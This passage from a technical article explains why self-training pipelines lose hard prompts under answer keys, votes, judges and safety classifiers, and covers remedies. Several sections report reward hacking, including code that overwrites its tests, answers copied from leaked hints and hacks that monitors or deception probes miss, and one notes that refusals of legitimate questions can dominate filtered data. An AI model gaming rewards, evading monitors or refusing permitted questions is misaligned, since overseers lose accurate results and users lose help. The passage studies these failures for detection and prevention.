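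A prompt can end up with no surviving samples for different reasons. Some prompts get no correct answer by chance. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems with no correct answer in 128 samples, and a fresh batch of 128 solved about 19.5% of them. Other prompts have a correct response that the automatic checker missed. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) audited 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each with 256 responses, by sampling further and reading the existing output. It found such missed responses for some of the apparently unsolved problems. It also found three cases in which the checker accepted a response that reached the right answer through an invalid derivation.

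A wrong reference answer is harder to spot. One clue is that the model repeatedly gives the same "wrong" answer to a prompt. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* attributes this pattern to a systematic misunderstanding by the model, but an error in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Running a much stronger model on the unsolved prompts helps distinguish the two. *X-Coder* does this with GPT-5, whose solution passed fewer than a fifth of the tests on 3.1% of the tasks. The paper treats those tasks as probably ambiguous, unsolvable or wrongly tested.

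Drawing more samples from the same model cannot show whether the problems it fails are too hard for it or have faulty tests, because the share of problems solved levels off in both cases. In *UniCode* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 66.1% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt and 83.5% within eight, and two further attempts added nothing. The remaining 16.5% could be of either kind.

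## Votes, judges and safety classifiers as checks

The coverage figures above mostly come from checks against a fixed standard, such as a reference answer or unit tests. Many prompts have neither, so engineers need a check that estimates quality, which may be a vote among the model's own samples, a score from a second model, or a classifier for unsafe content. With these checks, a prompt's acceptance rate also depends on how much the samples or graders agree, so a prompt that the model answers well can still have no surviving samples.

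### Majority votes

Majority voting began as a way to answer questions. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), a model works through a question several times, and its answer is the most common final result. The paper suggests using the method to produce training data, but notes that sampled reasoning is sometimes incorrect or nonsensical.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used voting to filter training data for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. They drew 32 responses to each question, treated the most common final answer as correct, and fine-tuned the model on every response that reached it, without using reference answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with voting at test time both before and after fine-tuning.

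This procedure loses almost no questions, because some answer is always the most common. Disagreement only reduces the number of examples a question supplies. A question on which all 32 responses agree supplies four times as many as one whose winning answer has eight votes. Huang and colleagues required high agreement only for extra questions that the model had written itself. They could tolerate some wrong winners because, on GSM8K, answers with more votes were more often right, so wrong winners tended to have few votes and add few examples.

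Questions start to drop out when a pipeline sets a minimum vote share, where vote share is the fraction of samples that give the winning answer. The invented example below has five questions, ten samples per question and a minimum of 0.6. The last three columns count the responses that each check keeps.

| Question | Winning answer | Answer key | Vote | Vote with minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
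| A. Familiar | correct, 10 votes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B. Moderate | correct, 7 votes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C. Hard | correct, 4 votes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D. Hard | wrong, 5 votes | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| E. Common mistake | wrong, 9 votes | 1 | 9 | 9 |

An answer key keeps all five questions and 24 correct responses. The plain vote also keeps all five, but 14 of its 35 responses are wrong. The minimum share removes C and D and leaves 26 responses, including 9 wrong ones, all from E. Raising the minimum to 0.8 would also remove B, leaving 19 responses, including the same 9 wrong ones. Confident errors like E are probably much rarer in real data than in this table, but no minimum share can remove them without also removing correct answers that have less agreement.

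Drawing more samples makes C less likely to pass a vote filter. With a minimum share of 0.6, C's correct answer, which the model gives 40% of the time, qualifies in 17% of batches of 10 but in only 0.8% of batches of 40. A larger batch measures the model's true vote share more precisely, and C's is below the minimum. With an answer key, more samples help C, which has a 99.4% chance of at least one survivor among ten samples and a higher chance with each further sample.

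Some pipelines also drop questions with very high agreement, because the model has little left to learn from them. R-Zero, a method in which one model writes questions and another learns to solve them, keeps questions with a vote share between 0.3 and 0.8. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, took 200 questions from each round of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether they were valid. Questions with missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions counted as invalid. In the fifth round, 39.5% of the questions were valid before the filter and 27.64% after it, so a valid question was about 0.6 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. This is probably because answers to an ambiguous question vary enough to put its vote share inside the range, while answers to a clear, solvable question often agree more than 80% of the time.

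The same range helped in *V-Zero* (2026), a method for training a model to reason about images with questions it generates itself. Removing the filter lowered two benchmark averages by 2.1 and 1.1 points. The paper attributes the filter's benefit to keeping out very easy questions and ambiguous or unsolvable ones. Li and colleagues' result casts doubt on whether it keeps out the ambiguous or unsolvable ones, at least for mathematics. The filter could still help overall by removing easy questions, even while raising the share of invalid ones.

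Other filters measure how the votes are split. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the ratio between the votes for the two most common answers, which tests more directly whether the vote is ambiguous. If one answer gets four votes and six others get one each, the first is a clear winner by this measure, although its vote share is only 0.4.

### The vote as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used voting to set rewards in reinforcement learning. They drew 32 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gave each response a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a prompt's responses cannot all fail if at least one contains a readable final answer. They discarded a prompt only when none did.

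Prompts now contribute nothing when every response agrees, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. On a question like E, training makes the nine wrong responses more probable and the one correct response less probable, so the model moves toward giving the same wrong answer every time.

On a set of 17,398 competition problems, held-out accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. By then the model was giving nearly the same final answer to every prompt, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 responses agree.

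Shafayat and colleagues delayed this collapse by deliberately keeping only the third of the problems with the highest vote shares under the base model. Accuracy continued to improve over three passes through the data and reached about the level of training with true answers on the full set. Their explanation is that making its answers agree is easier for the model than solving hard problems. The skew toward familiar questions helped here because the votes on the removed questions were the least reliable. Taking the vote once from the base model and keeping those answers fixed also stabilised training, without dropping the hard problems.

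### Judges and reward thresholds

A request for advice or a summary has no final answer to count, so pipelines pass each response to a judge, usually another language model, and keep those that it approves or scores above a threshold. Because single verdicts are noisy, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a model vote several times on each of its own answers and discards answers on which too few votes agree. Raising the required agreement made the remaining verdicts more accurate.

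Gaining that accuracy means losing prompts on which graders disagree. Suppose every prompt has four good responses, all of equal quality, and the judge votes ten times on each response. The judge approves with probability 0.95 per vote on clear-cut prompts and 0.6 on contested ones. If a response needs six approvals, 98% of contested prompts keep at least one response. If it needs eight, only 52% do, while clear-cut prompts lose almost no responses.

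Contested prompts are unlikely to be a random selection. Questions of advice, ethics and style allow several good answers, and a judge with a rubric that accepts only one recommendation can reject every response that makes a different one. If the model consistently favours a different recommendation, all K responses fail for the same reason.

A fixed threshold on a reward model's score has a similar weakness when scores are not comparable across prompts, as with Dong and colleagues' model. The threshold can then remove every response to a type of request that gets low scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

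These losses follow from how the checks work, but there appears to be no published count of the prompts that a judge or reward threshold removes for each type of request. The nearest evidence concerns single responses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) asked Qwen3 235B to detect reward hacking, meaning responses that earn the reward without doing the task. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest responses to coding problems and 25.4% of honest biographies. No usable threshold on its scores brought the biography rate down to their 5% target. The biography test had only 93 responses, so that rate is imprecise, but the gap is wide enough to show that one judge can be far stricter on one kind of task than on another.

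### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier flags responses that break a content policy. If a nurse asks what dose of insulin would be dangerous for an adult weighing 60 kg, every useful response gives a dose. A classifier that reacts to dangerous doses flags all of these responses, no matter how many are sampled.

Refusals pass a safety classifier. If a model refuses a legitimate question 5% of the time, 16 samples include at least one refusal with probability 56%. When all the other answers fail the classifier, the prompt stays in the training set with only refusals as examples, and training teaches the model to decline the question. If the pipeline also checks for helpfulness, the refusals fail too and the prompt is dropped. Coverage is higher without the helpfulness check, but the data are arguably worse.

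A classifier that wrongly flags honest responses removes more prompts entirely when its mistakes depend on the prompt than when they fall at random across responses. Wong and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect deception. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of honest responses in its validation data, the probe wrongly flagged 39.7% of them on coding problems. If those mistakes fell at random, a prompt with four honest responses would lose all four about 2.5% of the time. If they depended only on the prompt, the probe would flag either all four or none, and 39.7% of prompts would lose every response.

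The same overall error rate can thus produce very different losses, and an engineer can tell them apart only by logging flags per prompt. No published study seems to report how many legitimate prompts a safety classifier removes from a rejection-filtered training set. The insulin example shows why the loss could be large in medicine, security and other subjects where useful answers contain sensitive details.

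### Revising instead of rejecting

A pipeline can avoid losing prompts by revising failed responses instead of discarding them. Researchers at Anthropic did this for policy violations in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They collected prompts meant to elicit harmful content and sampled a response to each from a model trained only to be helpful. They then had the same model criticise each response against a written principle and rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten responses. No response has to pass a check at this stage, so every prompt contributes examples. When a task has an answer key, the pipeline can also test whether the rewrite corrected a wrong solution.

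Without a check, poor revisions also enter the training data. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied the method to the much smaller Llama 3-8B and replaced the reinforcement learning stage with simpler training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The resulting model was less harmful but also less helpful, and its output showed signs of collapse, which Zhang attributed to the poor quality of the small model's own text. A check on the revised responses could remove the worst of them, but some prompts would then drop out again. If revision raises the acceptance rate, fewer prompts would drop out than with a check on the original responses.

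Engineers can also repair the prompt. Li and colleagues took 1,273 questions from R-Zero, of which 507 were invalid, and had GPT-5.6-Sol rewrite the invalid ones with as little change in difficulty as possible. A model trained on the original set averaged 46.54% accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks, and one trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91%. The comparison shows that invalid questions do harm, but it does not separate the benefit of repairing the 507 from that of leaving them out.

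### Dropping flagged reward hacks

Screening out reward hacks adds another check, which lowers the chance that any of a prompt's samples survive. The prompts most at risk are probably those that the model can't solve honestly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, the model that supplied the training examples sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. About 1.2% of the examples that passed the filter were hacks. When the researchers removed them before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning.

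Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested hacks that are harder to spot because the written reasoning looks plausible. In their mathematics data, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. For each response, they computed the direction in which training on it would push part of the model and compressed this into a short vector. They sorted the vectors into two clusters, and a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspected 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contained the hacks. Choosing samples for rejection fine-tuning by the resulting score reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task.

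They also studied multiple-choice questions, where a model can pass by guessing. If a model can't solve a five-option question and guesses randomly, it has an 83% chance of producing at least one survivor in eight samples. A screen that catches every guess turns the question back into a zero-survivor prompt. Some of the coverage that a screen removes therefore came only from guesses, and engineers should expect coverage to drop after screening even if the screen makes no mistakes.

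The clustering tends to split the data into groups of similar size, so its accuracy fell once hacks made up more than 90% of the responses. At that rate, a prompt is also more likely to have no honest responses.

In reinforcement learning, a flagged response can be left out of the advantage calculation, as Wong and colleagues did, or kept in the group with its reward set to zero. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large model from Xiaomi, describes using the second approach for confirmed hacks. The table applies both rules to groups of four, using the GRPO formula given earlier with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

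| Group | Leave hacks out | Set hacks' reward to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 honest pass, 1 honest failure, 2 hacks | pass +1, failure −1 | pass +1.73, others −0.58 |
| 1 honest pass, 3 hacks | no update | pass +1.73, hacks −0.58 |
| 1 honest failure, 3 hacks | no update | no update |
| 4 hacks | no update | no update |

In the second row, the honest pass is the only response left, so its reward equals the group average and its advantage is zero. Rejection fine-tuning would have kept it as a training example. When every response is a hack, both rules leave the prompt with no reward signal. In Wong and colleagues' implementation, only the KL term still acts on the flagged responses.

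Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let its code overwrite the tests, drawing a group of 16 responses for each prompt. They report that heavy screening leaves some groups with too few responses to give a useful advantage, which in effect shrinks the batch. Hacking still emerged in some runs that excluded responses flagged by a probe, because the probe missed some hacks, which kept their reward. Excluding a flagged hack also does not train the model against it, whereas a zero reward lowers its probability whenever the same group contains an honest pass.

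Flagged responses can also cluster on a single prompt. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model for office-style work, describes an audit of 4,352 task attempts that confirmed four hacks, all on the same task. The report attributes such hacks mainly to defects in the tasks and the tests. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a prompt whose samples are all flagged is a good place to look for a faulty check. The MiMo-V2.6 team used hacks found during training to locate and fix weaknesses in its training environments.

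## How the skew changes over repeated rounds of self-training

In each round of self-training, the acceptance rates determine the mix of training data. That mix affects which prompts the model gets better at, which changes the acceptance rates in the next round. This loop can widen or close the gap between easy and hard prompts, depending largely on whether training on easy prompts also helps with hard ones.

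An invented simulation shows both outcomes. It has equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, with starting acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.02. Each round draws K = 8 samples per prompt and trains on all the survivors. Training multiplies a group's odds of passing, p ÷ (1 − p), by 4 to the power s, where s is the group's share of the training data, so the odds would quadruple if the group supplied all the data and stay the same if it supplied none. In the version with transfer, half of the easy group's share is also added to the hard group's s.

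| Round | No transfer: hard prompts with a survivor | No transfer: hard share of data | Transfer: hard prompts with a survivor | Transfer: hard share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 3.8% | 15% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.6% | 28% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 16% | 2.3% | 49% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 17% | 2.2% | 74% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 17% | 2.3% | 93% | 22.4% |

Without transfer, the model comes to pass the easy prompts almost every time but barely improves on the hard ones, and in round 5 the filter still removes 83% of the hard prompts. With transfer, the odds of passing a hard prompt roughly double each round, and most of the lost prompts return to the training set, even though 96% of the first round's data came from easy prompts. The model in *STaR* similarly learned to add longer numbers after shorter ones.

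The first round looks the same in both cases, so an engineer can only tell which one applies by checking whether coverage of the hard prompts rises in the second round. Training on easy prompts could also make the model worse on hard ones. If each easy example lowered the odds on hard prompts by a quarter as much as a hard example raises them, the hard acceptance rate would fall to 0.006 by round 5, and fewer than 5% of hard prompts would have a surviving sample.

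### What each round carries forward

The simulation retries every prompt in every round. If a pipeline instead permanently dropped each prompt whose samples all failed, only 2% of the hard prompts would be left after three rounds of the transfer case (15% × 28% × 49%), even though the model could by then solve about half of all the hard prompts in eight samples. Retrying every prompt uses most of the samples on prompts the model has already mastered. AdaSTaR, a later variant of STaR, addresses this by favouring prompts that have had less training.

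Keeping survivors from earlier rounds also increases coverage, even if the model doesn't improve. A hard prompt whose acceptance rate stays at 0.02 has a 15% chance of a survivor in any one round, but a 55% chance of at least one over five rounds. However, some of the accumulated responses come from earlier, weaker models.

The skew also depends on where each round's training starts. If each round continues from the previous round's model, the model keeps what it learned earlier, including bad habits, and every round trains it more on the easy prompts. If each round restarts from the base model, earlier rounds affect it only through the training data. A pipeline that restarts and also discards old survivors can lose a hard prompt it had already solved, because a prompt with a survivor in round 2 but none in round 3 adds nothing to round 3's training.

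### The Matthew effect in vision-language models

In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) studied repeated self-training in models that reason about images. The Matthew effect is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that bring further advantages, and work on text-only models calls a similar pattern "tail narrowing". The dataset has 7,980 geometry problems, 7,183 for training and 797 for testing. In each of five rounds, the current model answered every training problem K times, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on only that round's correct responses.

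Drawing more samples helped at first but not later. With Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, K = 16 beat K = 4 by 3.89 points after round 1 but trailed it by 0.39 points after round 5. On 797 test problems, 0.39 points is about three problems, so the two settings ended roughly level.

Guo and colleagues graded difficulty by drawing 64 samples per problem and sorting the problems into five levels of similar size. In the filtered data at K = 16, 51.1% of the responses came from the easiest level and 1.5% from the hardest. The model's own responses averaged 277 tokens, compared with 395 in the original data, and a few had fewer than 10 tokens and no reasoning.

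They then tracked the mix over the rounds at K = 4. The share of the data from problems the model solved four times out of four grew, and the share from problems it solved once shrank. This is weaker evidence of a widening gap than it seems, because a problem that goes from one success to four moves from the shrinking group to the growing one. The transfer case of the simulation shows the same pattern at K = 4. Over five rounds, prompts solved every time go from 12% of the data to 77%, and prompts solved once go from 16% to 8%, while the hard prompts return to the data.

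The change in response length is better evidence, because the difficulty levels stay fixed. At K = 8, responses to problems at the hardest level shortened by 56.5% over the five rounds, to an average of 136 tokens, while those at the easiest level barely changed. Harder problems got longer responses in the first round, but by the fifth the hardest problems got the shortest responses.

Lucky guesses that pass the filter probably explain part of this. Some of the problems are multiple choice, so a model can guess the right answer without reasoning, and the few samples that survive for a hard problem may include many short guesses. Training on those would teach the model to answer hard problems without working them out. GPT-4.1 sorted the models' wrong test answers by type of error. The number with no reasoning rose from 4 before self-training to 36 after it for Qwen2-VL, but only from 0 to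 1 for InternVL2.5-4B, so the effect may be specific to some models.

### Four remedies and a self-correction test

Guo and colleagues tried four ways to rebalance the data:

- Threshold clipping keeps at most four correct responses per problem.
- Repeat-based padding copies each problem's correct responses until every problem that has any supplies K examples.
- Adaptive-weighted resampling draws one extra sample for each failed one, so a problem with 3 successes out of 8 gets 5 more samples.
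- Guided resampling, which builds on an earlier method for text models, Guided Self-Improvement, cuts a correct response into four steps and has the model continue from different points along it. It applies only to problems with few successes.

The table shows each remedy's gain in accuracy over plain self-training after five rounds, averaged over the geometry test set and two outside benchmarks, MathVerse and We-Math. Plain self-training alone raised accuracy from 31.2% to about 41% for Qwen2-VL, and from 41.7% to between 48% and 50% for InternVL2.5.

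| Remedy | Qwen2-VL, K = 8 | Qwen2-VL, K = 16 | InternVL2.5, K = 8 | InternVL2.5, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold clipping | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | −1.7 |
| Repeat-based padding | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| Adaptive-weighted resampling | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Guided resampling | +1.4 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.4 |

Padding and guided resampling helped in all four settings, by about 1.7 points on average. The paper's headline gain of 3.86 points is larger because it covers only the geometry test set and matches the average gain of the remedy that scored best there in each setting. Choosing the best remedy by its test score overstates the gain an engineer would get from picking one in advance.

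Only adaptive-weighted resampling can recover a prompt with no surviving samples within a round, by drawing K more samples for it. Clipping and padding work with existing survivors, and guided resampling needs a correct response to split. Padding gives every remaining problem equal weight, so what is left after padding roughly measures how much of the skew comes from lost prompts. With padding, the easiest level's share of Qwen2-VL's data at K = 16 fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, and the hardest level's rose from 1.5% to 6.6%. If the levels are equal in size, the hardest still had only about a quarter of the easiest level's coverage.

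The remedies also made Qwen2-VL skip reasoning more often when it answered wrongly. Of its wrong test answers, 182 had no reasoning after training with clipping and 153 after guided resampling, compared with 36 after plain self-training, even though the total number of wrong answers fell.

Guo and colleagues also gave the model its own failed responses, told it that there might be an error, and asked for a rewritten solution. They added the successful corrections to the training data. Because this method starts from failures, it can bring back a prompt with no surviving samples. Qwen2-VL averaged 42.87% when the corrected answer only had to be right, and 44.19% when the filter also removed corrections with too little reasoning. The second score is higher than that of any of the four remedies on the same model. The improvement also suggests that some corrections with right answers were poor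 training examples.

### Theorem provers that solve more each round

In formal theorem proving, repeated rounds have expanded the set of solved prompts. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied expert iteration to Lean, a language whose proof checker rejects any proof with a faulty step. This rules out most lucky passes. Each attempt was a tree search that tried many possible next steps, and the model then trained on the successful proofs.

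The loop first ran on about 25,000 statements from Lean's main library, Mathlib, with one attempt per statement per round. The number of proved statements rose from 17,390 (67.8%) in the first round to 19,476 (76.0%) in the ninth. The average proof shortened from 4.8 steps to 4.0, which is harmless here because every proof still has to pass the checker.

The model had trained on human proofs of those statements, so Polu and colleagues also generated 5,600 inequalities without proofs. They graded each inequality from 0 to 6 by how many known results the generator had combined to make it, and supplied proofs for only 100 separate easy statements. With retraining between rounds, the model proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the hardest grade, but it proved none in the same number of search rounds without retraining. Training on easier proofs therefore let the model prove a few statements that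 repeated sampling had not solved.

The loop appears to need prompts of intermediate difficulty. Polu and colleagues also wrote 327 Lean statements by hand, mostly from textbooks for school mathematics competitions, and had the model attempt each one eight times per round. The model had proved 100 of them by the end, which they took as a sign that the set had too few statements of intermediate difficulty. Adding the set and the inequalities still raised the pass rate on the validation half of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean, from 44.1% to 47.3% with 64 attempts per problem. The model had scored 41.2% before expert iteration.

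In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the method at a much larger scale, with up to 1.78 million statements, most of which language models had translated from ordinary mathematics problems. In each round, their model wrote 16 complete proofs per statement, and they trained on one correct proof for each solved statement. An existing prover supplied the first round's proofs. After eight rounds, they had solved more than 800,000 of the 1.64 million statements in their public dataset. The final model solved 57.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 50.0% for the prover used in the first round.

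About half the statements still had no proof, and some of the failures were due to how a statement was worded. Lin and colleagues used two translation models and give an example in which their prover proved one translation of a problem in 14 of 16 attempts and the other in none. Including both translations in the pool makes it more likely that at least one survives.

Their results also include a case of poor transfer between kinds of problem. The prover from the sixth round scored 56.6% on miniF2F but only 13.3% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, on which the original prover had scored 16.0%. Adding proofs from Mathlib to the training data raised the ProofNet score to 15.6% and lowered the miniF2F score to 54.1%. The training data was mostly competition problems, and the model did not learn enough of the skills needed for ProofNet from them.

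Provers also reach plateaus. *OptProver* (2026), a paper on a prover for optimisation problems, reports that the largest gain came in the first round and attributes the smaller gains after that to the hard problems that remain. In their work on BFS-Prover-V2, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) saw progress stall even with 3 million statements and about 10 million searches per round. They filtered out proof steps to which the model already assigned very high probability, which corrects the skew toward easy material at the level of individual steps. They also filtered out steps with very low probability, which were often needlessly complicated.

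When performance still stalled, they used the best current model to solve all the past problems again, kept only the most informative steps, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The new model scored lower at first, then passed the old model's best score. They think the old model had come to rely too heavily on certain proof styles. But because they restarted training, used better proofs, and filtered more strictly all at once, the result doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

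Another way past a plateau is to add new prompts. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system called STP, in which one model proposes statements that the current prover can barely prove, and the prover trains on them. These statements supply the intermediate steps missing from Polu and colleagues' textbook problems.

### Plateaus, reversals and model collapse

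Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when each new model trains on text generated by the one before it. Rare kinds of text tend to disappear first. Guo and colleagues cite research on model collapse as earlier evidence of an imbalance like the one they found. Rejection filtering shares the basic mechanism of model collapse, since a model produces little of what it handles badly and the next model then trains on even less of it.

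The closest match is the loss of variety that *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) reports over repeated rounds of self-training. Wu, Li and Liu trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, programming and common sense, with 50 samples per question. Some runs used rejection fine-tuning, some used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, and some alternated between the two. Accuracy rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or dipped slightly. Over the same period, the responses to each question became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used.

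The gap between easy and hard problems also widened. Wu and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH. Rejection fine-tuning lowered accuracy on these problems, while preference training raised it, but mainly on the easier levels. Preference training can use failed responses, but it has to pair them with correct ones, so it also drops questions that have no correct responses.

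Wu and colleagues also tested whether the later models had learned to solve new problems. They collected the test problems that a later model got right with its single most likely answer but the first-round model got wrong, then gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the extra rounds mostly made the model better at choosing answers it could already produce.

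That conclusion is probably too strong. When a problem's acceptance rate rises from zero to 0.1, the model's most likely answer is usually still wrong, so this test would miss the change. Such a problem is a lost prompt that could return to the training data. The hardest inequalities in Polu and colleagues' experiment were problems of this type. Lin and colleagues' results fit Wu and colleagues' account better. Adding GRPO after the last round raised their prover's score on miniF2F by 3.0 points with 32 attempts per problem but by only 0.4 points with 3,200, so most of the gain was on problems that the earlier model could already solve with enough attempts.

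The studies also differ in what each round carries forward, which may explain some of the disagreement.

| Study | Each round trains | On |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | the previous round's model | this round's responses |
| Guo and colleagues | the base model | this round's correct responses |
| Polu and colleagues | the base model | proofs from all rounds |
| Lin and colleagues | the base model | one proof per solved statement, from all rounds |

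Models in the two studies that accumulated data improved over eight rounds, while those in the other two levelled off within five. Accumulation may not be the cause, because the first two studies also worked on theorem proving, with far more prompts and a stricter check. Guo and colleagues tested accumulation directly and got mixed results. Training on the correct responses from all five rounds raised InternVL2.5's final average from 48.3% to 49.7% at K = 8, but left Qwen2-VL's unchanged at about 41.3% at K = 16. In both cases, this beat drawing the same total number of samples from the base model at once, by 1.6 points for InternVL2.5 and 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL. Repeated rounds therefore produced better training data than one large batch, even with the skew.

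Retraining on a fixed pool of prompts differs from model collapse in two ways. The engineer still has the full list of prompts, so a prompt missing from one round's data can return in the next. When a model trains only on generated text, there is no record of the kinds of text that have disappeared. The check can also come from outside the model. A reference answer or a proof checker keeps most wrong responses out of every round, however much the model has changed, so most errors don't build up.

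Accuracy can collapse over repeated rounds when the check depends on the model itself. This happened when Shafayat and colleagues rewarded agreement with the majority vote among the model's own answers, whereas training on the same problems with true answers kept improving accuracy. Both runs repeatedly sampled from their own model, so repetition alone did not cause the collapse. An external check does not prevent milder losses, such as less variety and shorter responses to hard problems, because a response can pass the check and still be a poor example to learn from.

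## Drawing more samples for prompts that fail

The most direct remedy for a prompt with no surviving samples is to draw more. If the prompt's acceptance rate is p, a 95% chance of at least one survivor takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) samples, or roughly 3/p when p is small. That is 149 samples at p = 0.02 and about 3,000 at p = 0.001.

Stopping at the first survivor saves samples. With a limit of 149 attempts, a prompt with p = 0.02 uses about 48 samples on average. But a prompt whose samples can never pass always uses the whole limit. If 2% of prompts are like that and the limit is 3,000, they add 60 samples per prompt to the dataset's average, which may be more than all the other prompts add.

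### A target number of correct responses

Tong and colleagues set a target for correct responses instead of fixing the number of attempts. Their method, difficulty-aware rejection tuning (DART), works as follows:

1. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL answers each of about 15,000 training questions from GSM8K and MATH until it has 192 correct responses or reaches a limit on attempts.
2. The share of wrong responses among all the samples for a question, called its fail rate, serves as the measure of difficulty.
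3. One dataset keeps 40 correct responses per question. A second keeps a number proportional to the fail rate, up to 192 for the hardest questions and at least one for every question.
4. Each dataset also includes the original human-written solutions and has about 590,000 examples.

The table gives the average cost of each target, calculated from the acceptance rate and ignoring the limit on attempts.

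| p | Samples for a 95% chance of one survivor | Samples for 40 correct responses | Samples for 192 × fail rate correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 44 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 133 | 448 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 2,000 | 9,400 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 40,000 | 192,000 |

Tong and colleagues report that a limit of 2,048 attempts lets over 90% of questions reach 40 correct responses, using about 5 million samples in total. The proportional target needs a limit of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples to meet its target for as large a share of questions. Both limits fit the third row of the table, so roughly nine in ten of the questions probably have an acceptance rate above 0.02.

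The team went further and drew about 150 million samples, which brought over 95% of questions to their targets and took about 160 days of computing on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Raising the share from 90% to 95% therefore took about ten times as many samples, most of which probably went to a small number of very hard or faulty questions. Tong and colleagues suspect that stopping at 85% or 90% would produce nearly as good a model, but they did not test this.

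Some of the efficiency came from a high sampling temperature, which makes responses more random. They tried values from 0.3 to 1.8 and chose 1.6, because raising the temperature produced correct responses faster until the output became nonsense at 1.7. Zelikman and colleagues had found that a higher temperature mostly added correct answers reached through wrong reasoning.

### What the extra samples bought

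Tong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each dataset and on an equal-sampling baseline of the same size. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Equal sampling | 40 correct per question | Proportional to fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

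The two weaker models gained between 3.1 and 4.5 points, and the two stronger ones about one point or less. Tong and colleagues think the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these questions, so new questions would help them more than new responses. Tong and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

The proportional dataset raised Llama3-8B's score on MATH by 6.9 points, but it lowered GSM8K scores for all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The dataset with 40 responses per question did not lower any model's GSM8K score. Weighting the data toward hard questions therefore seems to slightly lower scores on easy ones.

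When Tong and colleagues added one correct response for every question that the baseline had missed, accuracy on MATH barely changed. The baseline missed about 15% of MATH's 7,500 training questions, so this adds only about 1,100 examples to a dataset that can hold hundreds of thousands. The effect was larger on GSM8K, whose questions are easier. In small datasets with the proportional target, guaranteeing one response per question raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. A dataset can therefore have high coverage but still contain too few examples of hard questions to affect training.

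### Retrying in stages

Engineers can sample in stages, retrying only the problems still unsolved, so they don't have to estimate difficulty in advance. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, drew 2 samples per problem, then 10 for those with no correct response, then 100 for those that still had none.

The calculation below applies this schedule to the invented groups from the section on acceptance rates.

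| Group | p | Samples per prompt | Coverage | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 2.1 | about 100% | 31% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 8.3 | about 100% | 40% |
| Hard | 0.02 | 90.1 | 90% | 29% |

Staging uses an average of 33 samples per prompt, whereas equal sampling would need 112 to reach the same coverage of the hard group. Staging also removes most of the repetition, because sampling stops after two samples for easy prompts. With equal sampling, the shares were 74%, 25% and 2%.

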